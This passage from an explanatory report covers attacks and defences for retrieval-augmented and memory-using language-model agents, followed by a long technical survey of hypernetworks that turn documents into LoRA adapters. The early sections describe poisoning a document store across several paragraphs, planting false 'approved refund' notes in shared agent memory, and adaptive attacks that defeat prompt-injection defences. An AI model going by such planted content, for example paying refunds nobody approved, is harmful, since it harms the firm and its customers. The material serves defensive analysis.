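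An attacker can also spread a false claim over several documents so that none of them looks suspicious alone. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) planted five short paragraphs for each question and devoted only about a fifth of each to the false claim. To plant a false refund limit of $5,000, an attacker might write one paragraph that describes generous refund rules in the industry, another that treats a high limit as common knowledge, and a third that briefly mentions $5,000.

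They tested this in 108 configurations and used regression to estimate the effect of each setting. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the attack's success rate by 7.6 percentage points, because more of the planted paragraphs reached the model together. Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the rate by 8.4 points, while poisoning the second copy as well raised it by 11.0. Retrieving more passages can therefore help both legitimate searches and attacks spread across several passages.

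Pereira and colleagues also scored how visible the poisoning was in each document, and most of the text passed as normal. They designed the scoring rules themselves, and the rules give the most weight to stating the false claim openly, which the attack is designed to avoid. The test suggests that checking documents one at a time can miss a coordinated attack, but it doesn't show how well a trained reviewer would do.

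### Poisoned memory

Outsiders can also steer an agent through its long-term memory, which is a document store that the agent itself writes to. Suppose a shopper writes that a manager has approved refunds of up to $5,000 without review, and the agent saves this as a useful fact. The agent may retrieve the note when it serves the next, honest shopper, and pay a refund that nobody approved.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user could plant harmful records in an agent's memory through conversation alone, using an attack called MINJA. The attack works when several users share the same memory. Giving each user a separate memory would confine the damage to the attacker's own cases, but the agent could no longer apply what it learned from one shopper to another.

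Memory poisoning is also harder to clean up than a single bad conversation, because the agent may have used the false note to write others that would remain after the original is deleted. The software should record where each note came from and which later notes depended on it. It should also keep shoppers' unverified claims out of the part of memory that holds company rules.

### When harmless documents weaken refusals

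Retrieval can make a model less safe even if nobody has tampered with the store. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), An, Zhang and Dredze at Bloomberg sent more than 5,000 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieved passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

The models gave harmful answers even when the retrieved passages were harmless, so unsafe documents were not the main cause. A model can combine harmless facts in a harmful way, or add dangerous details from its own training despite an instruction to use only the documents. Developers usually train and test refusals with short prompts, so that training may also not carry over to prompts full of reference material. This last explanation is plausible, but the rates don't prove it.

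The refunds agent probably won't retrieve much that helps with dangerous requests. Still, a safety score for the base model without retrieval isn't evidence about the finished agent, so the firm should repeat the tests with its own documents in the prompt.

### How well the defences work

The simplest response to poisoning is to control who can write to the store. The firm could let only authorised employees edit refund policies, and it could keep complaints in a separate collection that the agent never uses as a source of rules. This won't help if an employee's account is compromised, and it is impossible for an agent that searches the open web. Much of the research therefore assumes that a planted document is already in the store.

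*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between passages to find the bad ones. The model answers the question from each of the top ten passages separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model writes its final answer from that group. If two groups are the same size, the program keeps the one with higher-ranked passages.

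If the contradiction checker never made mistakes, this method would keep exactly the honest passages as long as fewer than half were planted. For an imperfect checker, the proof assumes that attackers control at most a fifth of the passages and that the checker's error rates are limited. The guarantee gets stronger as the number of passages grows.

Shen and colleagues tested the defence with one injected document among ten. On a set of questions about current events, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 49% without the defence when the injected document ranked first, and from 76% to 70% with it. Mistral-7B was more vulnerable to an injected document in last place, which cut its accuracy from 64% to 12% without the defence and from 70% to 60% with it. The defence itself barely lowers accuracy, but it requires an extra model call for every passage.

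Voting across passages suits web searches, where many sites may report the same fact, but a refunds store might state the current limit only once. If the search returns that page along with a forged page giving a $5,000 limit and eight passages that mention no limit, the program discards the eight and is left with a tie. The higher-ranked page wins, and an attacker can raise the forgery's rank by wording it to match likely questions closely. Even without an attacker, three leftover copies of the old $500 policy would outvote the new one.

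Zhurekbay and colleagues tested other defences against the five single-document attacks. AstuteRAG, which compares the passages with the model's own knowledge, cut the attacks' success rates to 4–12% on GPT-5.2, but the rates remained at 31–77% on the smaller GPT-5-mini. RobustRAG, which takes a vote across separate groups of passages, left rates of 8–37% on GPT-5.2. AstuteRAG's good result depends on the model already being able to answer the question, so it would offer little protection when the question is about a private refund limit.

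One defence against prompt injection, which researchers at Microsoft call spotlighting, marks or encodes retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Hines, Lopez and colleagues reported in 2024 that it cut the success rate of injections from more than 50% to below 2%, but those attacks weren't designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including spotlighting, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Marking the text still seems worthwhile against careless attackers, but the model can ignore the marks.

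*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that enforces the separation in code. One model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any outside text. Another model reads the outside text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that data against security rules before every tool call. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

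That is a small loss for a guarantee that holds even if retrieved text misleads the model. But the guarantee depends on the rules, and it doesn't ensure that documents are accurate. If the rules let the agent take its refund limit from a retrieved page, a forged page can still raise the limit.

For the refunds agent, the payment code should get the $200 limit from a protected database and reject any larger payment without a recorded approval. The email tool should send replies only to the address on the order, and the chat page shouldn't load images from outside sites. While reading a shopper's complaint, the agent could have access only to one retailer's prices for the items in that order. With these limits, an injected instruction could still cause a wrong refund of up to $200 or reveal the few prices in the prompt, but it couldn't cause a $5,000 payment or send South's price list to North.

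## How does a hypernetwork write weights on demand?

A hypernetwork can turn the edited refund policy into a LoRA adapter in less than a second because its developers have already trained it on a huge number of other documents.

### From whole networks to adapters

The term "hypernetwork" comes from Ha, Dai and Le's *HyperNetworks* (2016). Their hypernetwork took a list of numbers representing one layer of a second network and output that layer's weights. An image classifier built this way gave respectable results with fewer numbers to learn than the best models of the time. Another version changed a text-processing network's weights as that network moved through its input, and came close to the best published results at predicting text.

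Generating all of a network's weights is still practical when the network is tiny. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) does this for one-dimensional pattern puzzles. The hypernetwork takes a few solved examples as input and outputs every weight of a small model, which can then run on new inputs without the hypernetwork.

A language model has far too many weights for a hypernetwork to generate them all. *HyperZip* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to generate only the two thin LoRA matrices for each full matrix.

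*Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024) describes HyperTuning, a 2023 system in which one copy of the language model T5 read a few solved examples of a task and generated LoRA weights for another copy. The paper adds that generated weights can build on what a frozen model already does well.

Text-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in 2025, generates adapter weights from only a description of the task. According to *LatentSkill* (2026), a small network takes in representations of the task, the layer and the type of matrix, and outputs the adapter weights for that matrix. The system uses the same network for every matrix it adapts, without modelling how the layers affect each other.

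Text-to-LoRA was trained on example answers for many tasks, so it is better suited to changing what a model does than to storing facts. A description such as "check the refund limit before paying" might produce a useful behavior. When some of its developers later gave it whole documents, it stored the content poorly.

### How Doc-to-LoRA reads a document

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork for documents. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. The hypernetwork has 309 million weights of its own. It generates an adapter for one matrix in each of Gemma's layers, the down projection, which turns 9,216 numbers into 2,304.

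Suppose the firm supplies a refund policy of 500 tokens. The base model reads the policy with its weights unchanged, and the software saves the activations that enter each layer. For each of the 26 layers, this gives 500 lists of 2,304 numbers, one list per token. The hypernetwork doesn't have to learn to read English, because the base model has already processed the text.

The hypernetwork now has to turn any number of token lists into an adapter of fixed size. It does this with cross-attention. It has eight learned lists of numbers, called latents, which start out the same for every document. Each latent scores all the tokens and takes a weighted average of them:

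u_i = Σ_n a_in V(z_n), where a_in = exp(q_i · K(z_n)) / Σ_m exp(q_i · K(z_m))

Here q_i is latent i, z_n is the list of activations for token n, and K and V are learned matrices. (Software normally also divides the scores by a constant.) The weights a_in add up to 1. If a latent's scores were 3 for "$200", 1 for "refunds" and 0 for "the", the weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the average would mostly reflect "$200". These scores are invented; in practice, training determines how each latent scores tokens.

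The hypernetwork repeats this step across eight blocks, so what a latent has already gathered can influence what it gathers next. The output is eight lists of 512 numbers for each layer, whether the document had 500 tokens or 5,000.

Two output heads per layer then convert these lists into weights. One head turns each list into a row of A, with 9,216 numbers, and the other turns it into a column of B, with 2,304. Eight lists give eight rows and eight columns, so the adapter has rank 8. The software multiplies BA by a scaling constant learned for that layer and adds the result to the frozen matrix.

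### Joining chunks and calculating the size

In the main experiments, Doc-to-LoRA splits long documents into chunks of up to 8K tokens (about 8,000) and generates a separate rank-8 adapter for each. It then stacks the A matrices on top of each other and puts the B matrices side by side. A 32K-token document has four chunks, so its adapter has rank 32. Multiplying the joined matrices gives the sum of the four corrections:

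BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃ + B₄A₄

A sum is the same in any order, so the adapter has no record of which chunk came first. The hypernetwork also processes each chunk separately, so if the refund rule is in one chunk and the gift-card exception is in another, the base model has to combine them when it answers. Retrieval has a similar problem with split passages, although the adapter always contains both parts.

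The adapter for one chunk has 8 × (9,216 + 2,304) = 92,160 numbers per layer, or 2,396,160 across all 26 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 4.8 megabytes. The rank-32 adapter is four times as large, with 9,584,640 numbers, or 19.2 megabytes.

The adapter is about 150 times the size of the document itself, since 32K tokens of English take up roughly 0.13 megabytes as plain text, at about four characters per token. But it reduces the memory the model needs while answering, because a model with the document in its prompt has to keep intermediate results for every token. In one test with a 128K-token document, Charakorn and colleagues measured more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory for this, compared with less than 50 megabytes with an adapter.

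The adapter's size also depends only on the number of chunks. A one-line notice about the $200 limit gets a rank-8 adapter, and so does a price list that fills all 8K tokens. Dense documents may need larger adapters. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version that generates rank-16 adapters, and it did better on two of three reading tests.

### Training by imitation

The hypernetwork learns by context distillation. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, the loss is:

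L = KL(p(y|x, c) ‖ p′(y|x))

Here p is the base model with the document in its prompt, and p′ is the same model with the generated adapter and no document. Ordinary context distillation minimises this quantity separately for each new document. Doc-to-LoRA minimises its average over millions of documents by training only the hypernetwork, which can then generate adapters for documents it has never processed.

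To prepare the training data, a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, writes ten questions about each web page. The base model answers each question with the page in its prompt, and the software records the scores of the 16 most likely tokens at every position. During training, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from the page. The base model then processes the same question and answer with the adapter but without the page, and the loss measures how much its probabilities differ from the recorded ones. The gradient passes back through the adapter to the hypernetwork.

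For example, when asked "What is the refund limit?", the model with the policy in its prompt might give "200" a probability of 95%. If the model with the adapter gives it only 20%, the divergence for that token is 1.34 (treating all other tokens as one alternative). If a better adapter raises the probability to 90%, the divergence falls to 0.02.

Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million documents, mostly educational web pages. They also tried training the hypernetwork to predict the answer tokens without matching the full probabilities. Halfway through training, this version reached 76.3% of the in-prompt score on a reading test, compared with 81.9% for the distilled version.

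Imitation also copies the base model's mistakes. If the base model misreads a policy in its prompt, training rewards the hypernetwork for generating an adapter that repeats the misreading. The base model's score with the document in its prompt is therefore a natural benchmark for the adapter.

### How much of a document survives

SQuAD is a reading test whose answers are phrases from short passages. With Doc-to-LoRA adapters and no passage in the prompt, Gemma reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in the prompt (81.4% in the paper's later tables). The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order. On ROPES, which asks the model to apply background information to a new situation, the figure was 90.6%. On DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic, it was 65.5%. Of the three tests, DROP is probably the closest to calculating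 a partial refund from a price list.

The hypernetwork's training data included examples from all three tests. Without them, the SQuAD figure rose slightly to 83.8%, but DROP fell to 57.4%.

The main comparison with ordinary distillation uses 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. In the long-document experiments, test documents were up to 32K tokens long, while the longest training example had 2,344 tokens.

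| Method | Share of in-prompt score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.857 | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation with 5 generated questions | 0.704 | 73 seconds |
| Distillation with 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.901 | 40 seconds |

The last method is a reference point, since nobody deploying an agent knows the next question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation with hundreds or thousands of generated questions to outperform Doc-to-LoRA, but it would take far longer.

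The 0.857 is relative to Gemma's score with the document in its prompt, cut short where necessary. That score was only 0.339 out of 1, so the adapter's actual score was about 0.29. Doc-to-LoRA did much worse on the other two long-document tests, with 48% of the in-prompt score on MultiFieldQA and 53% on QASPER. Distillation with 25 questions did better on MultiFieldQA, at 53%. With Mistral-7B as the base model, none of the methods that put long documents into weights did much better than giving the model no document. Charakorn and colleagues had no explanation for this.

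Another experiment hid a sentence with a four-digit "magic number" in a long text. The researchers trained a simplified Doc-to-LoRA on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, split into at most eight chunks. It then retrieved the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40K tokens, five times what Gemma can normally read at once. This is good evidence that joining many chunks works. But the question was the same throughout training and testing, so the hypernetwork could learn to store only the magic number. That makes the test easier than a refunds agent's job, which involves questions about any part of the policy.

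The document can also be an image. In one experiment, the hypernetwork was trained only on text but took its activations from a model that also processes images. With the resulting adapters, text-only Gemma could identify which of ten kinds of object was in a photograph 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. However, scores on the text tests fell, with SQuAD dropping to 70.5% of the in-prompt score.

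### SHINE's memory tokens

Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's adapter weights from the activations that enter that layer, so the adapter for layer 5 can't depend on anything the model computes in layer 20. *SHINE*, which a group led from Peking University presented in 2026, removes this restriction.

It adds 148 learned memory tokens to the end of the document and runs the whole sequence through the base model, Qwen3-8B. During this pass, an extra adapter trained for the purpose helps the model compress the document into the memory tokens. A small transformer then takes the memory tokens' activations from every layer and mixes them, alternating between attention across layers and attention across tokens. The attention across layers lets later layers influence the weights of earlier ones, as they do in gradient training.

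SHINE cuts the transformer's output into pieces and uses the numbers directly as A and B, without separate output heads. The size of the adapter therefore determines the number of memory tokens. A rank-8 adapter for all seven matrices in one layer of Qwen3-8B needs 606,208 numbers, and each memory token supplies 4,096, so SHINE needs 148 memory tokens. Across 36 layers, the adapter has about 21.8 million numbers, roughly nine times as many as Doc-to-LoRA generates for one chunk on the smaller Gemma.

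SHINE is also trained differently. It first learned from six billion tokens of text to generate adapters that let the model reproduce a document or complete one whose last 10% to 30% was missing. It then learned from questions with supplied answers, using the ordinary next-token loss instead of distillation.

These are its scores on several question-answering tests, measured by F1, which balances how much of the correct answer a reply contains against how much else it contains:

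| Test | No document | SHINE adapter | Document in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 15 questions per passage | 23.2 | 55.6 | 69.4 |
| SQuAD | 22.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD with added passages, about 2K tokens | 22.0 | 37.5 | 84.9 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

The adapters contain information from the documents, since every score is well above the score with no document. But adding irrelevant passages to SQuAD removed more than half of the adapters' gain, while the score barely fell when the model had the text in its prompt. The main version of SHINE handled at most 1,150 tokens in training, which may partly explain the loss. The refunds firm would probably get a better adapter from its two-page policy than from its whole policy library.

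On 2WikiMultihopQA, SHINE beat the unmodified model that could read the document. SHINE's training on question-answering data, which the unmodified model lacked, may have taught it to give answers in the form the test rewards, so its higher score doesn't necessarily mean that weights are a better place for the facts. The unmodified model also scored 27.8 without the document, so it already knew or could guess some of the answers. Doc-to-LoRA's 0.857 on the same test is therefore weaker evidence of how much the adapter stored.

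A recurrent version, SHINE-R, processes long documents chunk by chunk, and each chunk changes how the system encodes the next. It scored 22.0 on MultiFieldQA, compared with 11.7 without the document and 49.7 with the document in the prompt.

### A comparison by a competitor

The two papers used different base models, training data and scores, so their percentages aren't comparable. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared both systems with their own, CLIK. They retrained the two earlier systems on Qwen3-4B with the same web pages and had them generate adapters of the same rank for the same matrices. CLIK uses the frozen model's activations, as Doc-to-LoRA does, but generates the weights for all layers together, as SHINE does.

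The table gives the average F1 on six question-answering tests when the prompt asked for only the answer.

| System | Size of hypernetwork | Training, GPU-hours | Numbers generated per document | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | | | | 16.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.89 billion | 13,000 | 21.2 million | 13.6 |
| SHINE | 0.48 billion | 13,600 | 21.2 million | 21.2 |
| Larger SHINE | 1.00 billion | 23,700 | 21.2 million | 25.3 |
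| CLIK | 1.01 billion | 39,100 | 21.2 million | 30.0 |
| CLIK-B | 1.01 billion | 10,300 | 1.47 million | 26.4 |
| Document in prompt | | | | 50.4 |

Doc-to-LoRA scored lower than a model with no document, mostly because its replies were too long. Its recall on SQuAD was 79%, so its replies contained most of the words in the correct answers. Its precision was only 20% because most of the words in the replies weren't part of the answer. The adapter had stored a lot of the document's content, but the model no longer followed the instruction to be brief.

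The retraining may have caused some of this. Charakorn and colleagues had trained the original on many questions that came with an instruction to give only the answer, and Zhong and colleagues left such instructions out for every system. CLIK performed better than Doc-to-LoRA without them, which is a real advantage, but 13.6 probably understates how well the original Doc-to-LoRA would do. Even CLIK scored 20 points below the model with the document in its prompt.

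CLIK-B is the more useful result for a firm that needs many adapters. Zhong and colleagues noticed that adapters for different documents differed mostly in the B matrices of the down projections. CLIK-B therefore generates only those matrices and shares the other adapter weights between documents. It stores about 2.9 megabytes per document instead of 42 and keeps most of CLIK's accuracy, although it loses more on questions that combine several facts.

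### What happens as the networks grow

All these base models are small. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, measured how results change with size. All three work at Nace AI, and Saparov is also at Purdue University. According to the Executive Brief, Nace runs its agents on hypernetwork-generated adapters, so it has a commercial interest in the method looking promising.

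They built questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained hypernetworks from scratch to read a few facts and generate a rank-4 adapter. Usually there were four facts, one of them relevant to the question. They then fitted the loss to a power law:

L = a x^b

x is the quantity being varied, and a more negative b means the loss falls faster as x grows. For the width of the hypernetwork, b was −0.096, so doubling the width multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.096) = 0.936, a fall of 6.4%. Doubling the number of layers lowers the loss by 5.9%, doubling the number of facts per example lowers it by 5.4%, and doubling the size of the base model lowers it by 14.5%.

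Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that limited computing power is better used on a larger base model than on a larger hypernetwork. This is plausible, but they compared widths, layer counts and model sizes, and doubling each of these takes a different amount of computing. Their largest hypernetworks were also impractical, with about 2.5 billion weights to adapt a model that has 1.5 billion.

They also trained the same base models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The table uses their exponents to show how much the loss falls each time the base model doubles in size.

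| Questions | Hypernetwork | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as in training | 14.5% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| New subjects | 12.0% | 9.9% | 11.9% |
| New subjects, reworded | 7.1% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| New subjects, multiple choice | 11.2% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Dhankhar and colleagues argue that the hypernetwork's advantage on new subjects would keep growing with larger models. Their fits use five model sizes (four for full fine-tuning), the largest with 14 billion weights, so extrapolating to much larger models is speculative.

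More seriously, the paper is unclear about whether the hypernetwork could use the facts during the tests. It says that the adapter is fixed and that no method can consult the facts at test time, but elsewhere it describes the hypernetwork generating adapters from the facts at that point. If the hypernetwork received the relevant fact and the fine-tuned models didn't, the comparison was unfair. If the hypernetwork didn't receive it either, the test can't measure how well an adapter stores a given fact, because no fact in the evaluation questions appeared in the training set. The results support the claim that hypernetworks improve smoothly with size, but they are weak evidence that an adapter would retain the $200 limit better than a fine-tuned model would.

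Hernández-Lobato's *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* is a proposal and doesn't settle how the method would perform at larger scale.

### The cost of training and the cost per adapter

The 0.2 or 0.3 seconds that these papers report is only the time to generate one adapter, once the hypernetwork has been trained. Training Doc-to-LoRA for Gemma took about five days on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which is about 960 GPU-hours, or 3.5 million GPU-seconds.

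Charakorn and colleagues timed the methods on a single H200, so we can estimate how many documents the hypernetwork must process before the GPU time it saves matches the time spent training it. It takes about 7,400 documents compared with distillation using 25 questions, which takes 465 seconds per document, and about 48,000 compared with the quicker version using five questions. These estimates leave out the preparation of the training data and any difference in quality.

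The firm with two retailers and an occasional policy change would never reach those numbers, so it would need a hypernetwork that somebody else had already trained for its base model. If it later switched to a newer model, it would need a new hypernetwork, because Doc-to-LoRA requires retraining for each base model.

Once a suitable hypernetwork is available, it can generate each adapter quickly. Doc-to-LoRA took 0.2 seconds on the long documents when it generated all the layers at once, using 11.5 gigabytes of extra memory. Generating one layer at a time took 0.55 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes. SHINE took 0.3 seconds to generate an adapter for a passage. The adapter then shortened a conversation of 15 questions from 14.2 seconds to 11.0, because the model no longer had to process the passage. The first conversation therefore saved more time than it took to generate the adapter.

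The firm must also be able to read the base model's activations and load an adapter into it. The firm can do both with an open model on its own servers, but providers of closed models usually allow neither.

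## How reliable are agents that run on generated weights?

Generated adapters have made small agents much better at simulated housework and online shopping. The adapters are less reliable when a document contradicts something the base model already knows, or when the agent has to combine a fact in its adapter with a fact from somewhere else.

### Adapters tested in agents

Many agents have a library of skill documents, which describe procedures such as how to search a house for an object. The agent's software normally puts the relevant document in the prompt at every step. *LatentSkill* instead uses a hypernetwork, with the same design as SHINE's, to turn each document into an adapter for Qwen3-8B. The researchers first trained the hypernetwork on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub. They then trained it on 737 recordings of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, carrying out tasks, and it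 learned to generate adapters that made Qwen take the same actions as o3.

The first test was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. The second was Search-QA, seven sets of questions that the agent answers with a search tool. The scores are the percentage of tasks completed or questions answered correctly.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | Search-QA |
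|---|---|---|---|
| No skill document | 43.6 | 47.0 | 28.1 |
| Document in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 | 32.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, document in the prompt | 53.6 | 51.5 | 34.2 |
| SHINE adapter | 59.3 | 61.2 | 34.1 |
| LatentSkill adapter | 74.3 | 69.4 | 35.6 |

The fully fine-tuned model and SHINE were trained on the same o3 recordings, so the recordings alone don't explain LatentSkill's lead. The adapters also cut the text Qwen read at each ALFWorld step by about 64%. On Llama3-8B, using the adapter beat putting the document in the prompt by 15.7 points in familiar settings and 7.4 points in new ones.

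The main tests were fairly easy. They used the same eight skills as the training recordings and assumed the software had already picked the right one. The 74.3% also matches the best score from nine adapter strengths tried on those same tasks, so it may be slightly too high. When the researchers reworded the skill documents, that score fell to 67.9%, while the score with the document in the prompt fell only from 52.9% to 50.7%. An employee who tidies the wording of a policy could therefore change how well the agent works.

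LatentSkill generates an adapter before the agent starts, while *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates a new one after every failed attempt. A supervisor, which can be the agent's own model or a stronger one, reads the record of the failure and writes feedback. The hypernetwork turns the instructions, some examples and the recent feedback into an adapter that replaces the previous one, and the agent tries again. The agent runs on Qwen3-4B, and the hypernetwork starts from the one in Doc-to-LoRA.

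These are the success rates on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. The ALFWorld scores are averages over familiar and new settings.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting, one attempt | 57.2 | 18.8 |
| vSFT, first attempt | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| Feedback in the prompt, up to 10 attempts | 78.8 | 30.8 |
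| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (GiGPO) | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| vSFT, up to 10 attempts | 92.7 | 49.0 |

When agents had up to ten attempts at a task, feedback worked much better in an adapter than in the prompt. That is useful for tasks an agent can safely repeat, such as writing code until it passes a test. But a refunds agent can't safely retry payments, and it may get no feedback when a payment is wrong. Its first attempt matters most, and on first attempts vSFT did much worse than either reinforcement learning method.

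Researchers have also tried generated adapters in software engineering. *LatentSkill* describes Parametric Skills, which turns free-form skill documents into adapters. Wen and colleagues cite Code2LoRA, which generates adapters for coding models from code repositories.

The base models in the LatentSkill and vSFT experiments are small by current standards. Qwen3-4B has less than 5% as many active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token) as Qwen3.8-Max, a large model that Wen and colleagues also tested. Without an adapter, Qwen3.8-Max completed 87.1% of ALFWorld tasks on one attempt and 99.7% with feedback in its prompt. The small agent also reached 99.7%, but only after its hypernetwork had trained on a stronger model's runs, and with that model as its supervisor. These experiments are good evidence that an adapter can help a weak agent, but they don't show that it would add much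 to a strong one.

### The override gap

Suppose the firm once fine-tuned its agent on the $500 limit and now generates an adapter from the $200 policy. The base model already gives "$500" a higher probability than "$200", so the adapter has to reverse that order.

In *The Override Gap*, Cheng, Shi and Li (2026) generated Doc-to-LoRA adapters from short documents and tested how often a model with these adapters could answer questions about the documents without seeing them. When the documents described invented companies and people, Gemma 2B answered 96.7% of 245 questions correctly. When the documents contradicted something the model knew, for example by naming Birmingham as the capital of the UK, it gave the document's answer to only 53.1% of 194 questions.

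A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The document's answer beats the old one when

Δ_adapter > Δ_old

Δ_old is the old answer's lead in the base model, and Δ_adapter is how far the adapter shifts the scores towards the new answer. If we ignore all other answers, the probability of the new one is

P(new) = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ_old − Δ_adapter))

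Suppose, using invented numbers, that "$500" leads the new limit, "$200", by 4 logits, and the adapter shifts the scores by 3 toward "$200". The new limit still trails by 1, so its probability is 0.27. If an engineer multiplies the adapter by 1.5 and the shift grows in proportion, the shift becomes 4.5 and the probability rises to 0.62.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the failures to the hypernetwork's training, which rewarded adapters that reproduced a document's content, regardless of how strongly the base model favored a different answer. The training therefore didn't favor generating a stronger adapter when the old answer was stronger. They first describe the adapter's shift as roughly constant, but it varied a lot between documents in their measurements, and they then settle on the weaker claim that the shift doesn't depend on the strength of the old answer.

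The best evidence for this account comes from sorting the 194 questions by the probability the base model assigned to the old answer. The adapter won 68% of the time in the quarter where that probability was lowest and 16% in the quarter where it was highest. On Mistral-7B the pattern was less gradual. The adapter won 55% to 59% of the time in the three lower-probability groups and 19% in the highest, which had only 16 questions.

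Cheng and colleagues also report that the inequality correctly predicted the result of every question, and call this their strongest validation. It is closer to a tautology than a validation, because they calculated Δ_adapter from the change in the two answers' scores after the adapter was attached. Subtracting Δ_old from Δ_adapter therefore just gives the new answer's final lead.

Two proposed methods strengthen an adapter without retraining the hypernetwork. Selective boosting finds the quarter of the layers where the adapter's weights are largest and multiplies the adapter there by 1.75. Conflict-aware boosting first runs the question through the base model without the adapter. If the output is "I don't know", the software uses the ordinary adapter. If the output is a confident answer, the software doubles the adapter in a third of the layers. This extra step makes a reply take about 60%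 longer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Gemma 2B, counting the document's version as correct.

| Method | New facts | New fact combined with a known one | Contradicts a lesser-known fact | Contradicts an established fact | Contradicts a basic fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 97.6 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |
| Ordinary adapter | 96.7 | 68.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
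| Selective boosting | 95.5 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Conflict-aware boosting | 97.1 | 64.0 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |

On contradictions, conflict-aware boosting did better than a plain prompt containing the document, but worse than a prompt that also told the model to trust the document over its own knowledge. On the 130 harder contradictions, Gemma gave the document's answer 76.9% of the time with boosting, 63.8% with the plain prompt and 99.2% with the added instruction. Mistral-7B scored 98.3% even with the plain prompt, on a sample of 60.

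Cheng and colleagues object that somebody has to know about a conflict to write that instruction, and that an attacker who controls the prompt could remove it. The first objection hardly applies to the refunds firm, which knows it changed the limit and can put such an instruction in every prompt.

The right boost also differs between models. On Qwen-4B, where the generated adapters were weaker, the adapter overrode the model's original answer in only 35.6% of contradictions. Tripling the adapter's strength in a quarter of the layers raised that figure to 74.7%. One document may also correct several facts at once. When the researchers joined three documents that contradicted what the model knew, the ordinary adapter changed 3 of 18 answers and conflict-aware boosting changed 8. An agent given a new refund policy that revises the limit, the deadline and the gift-card rule might therefore apply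 only some of the changes.

For a firm that never fine-tuned its agent on the old limit, the 96.7% on new facts is the more relevant figure.

### Unrelated questions and stronger adapters

An adapter stays active whatever the shopper asks. To see what this does, Charakorn and colleagues generated Doc-to-LoRA adapters from text that had nothing to do with the SQuAD questions they then asked. One text was the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and the other was a chapter from a book. These are the SQuAD scores, where 1 is perfect:

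| Method | Assistant sentence | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 0.096 | 0.126 |
| Ordinary distillation, 10 questions | 0.211 | 0.203 |

All the scores are low because neither text contains the answers. Even so, an adapter made from one harmless sentence cut the score by more than half, while ordinary distillation did not. Charakorn and colleagues suspect the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training data was. They suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data.

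This suggests that an adapter made from the refund policy could worsen the refunds agent's answers about delivery times or faulty plugs. The size of the effect is hard to predict. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Gemma 2B scored 88.5% on 26 general multiple-choice questions without an adapter and 90.8% with one made from an unrelated document. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its score fell from 31.5% to 28.0% with the ordinary adapter and to 20.2% with conflict-aware boosting. Mistral-7B's score on the same questions rose from 65.5% to 68.0% with conflict-aware boosting.

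Larger boosts do more harm. On a sample of SQuAD questions, the ordinary adapter scored 70.0%. Tripling its strength in every layer lowered the score to 47.5%, while tripling it only in the strongest quarter of the layers lowered the score to 64.2%. Boosting only those layers by the recommended factor of 1.75 lowered the score by 0.4 points.

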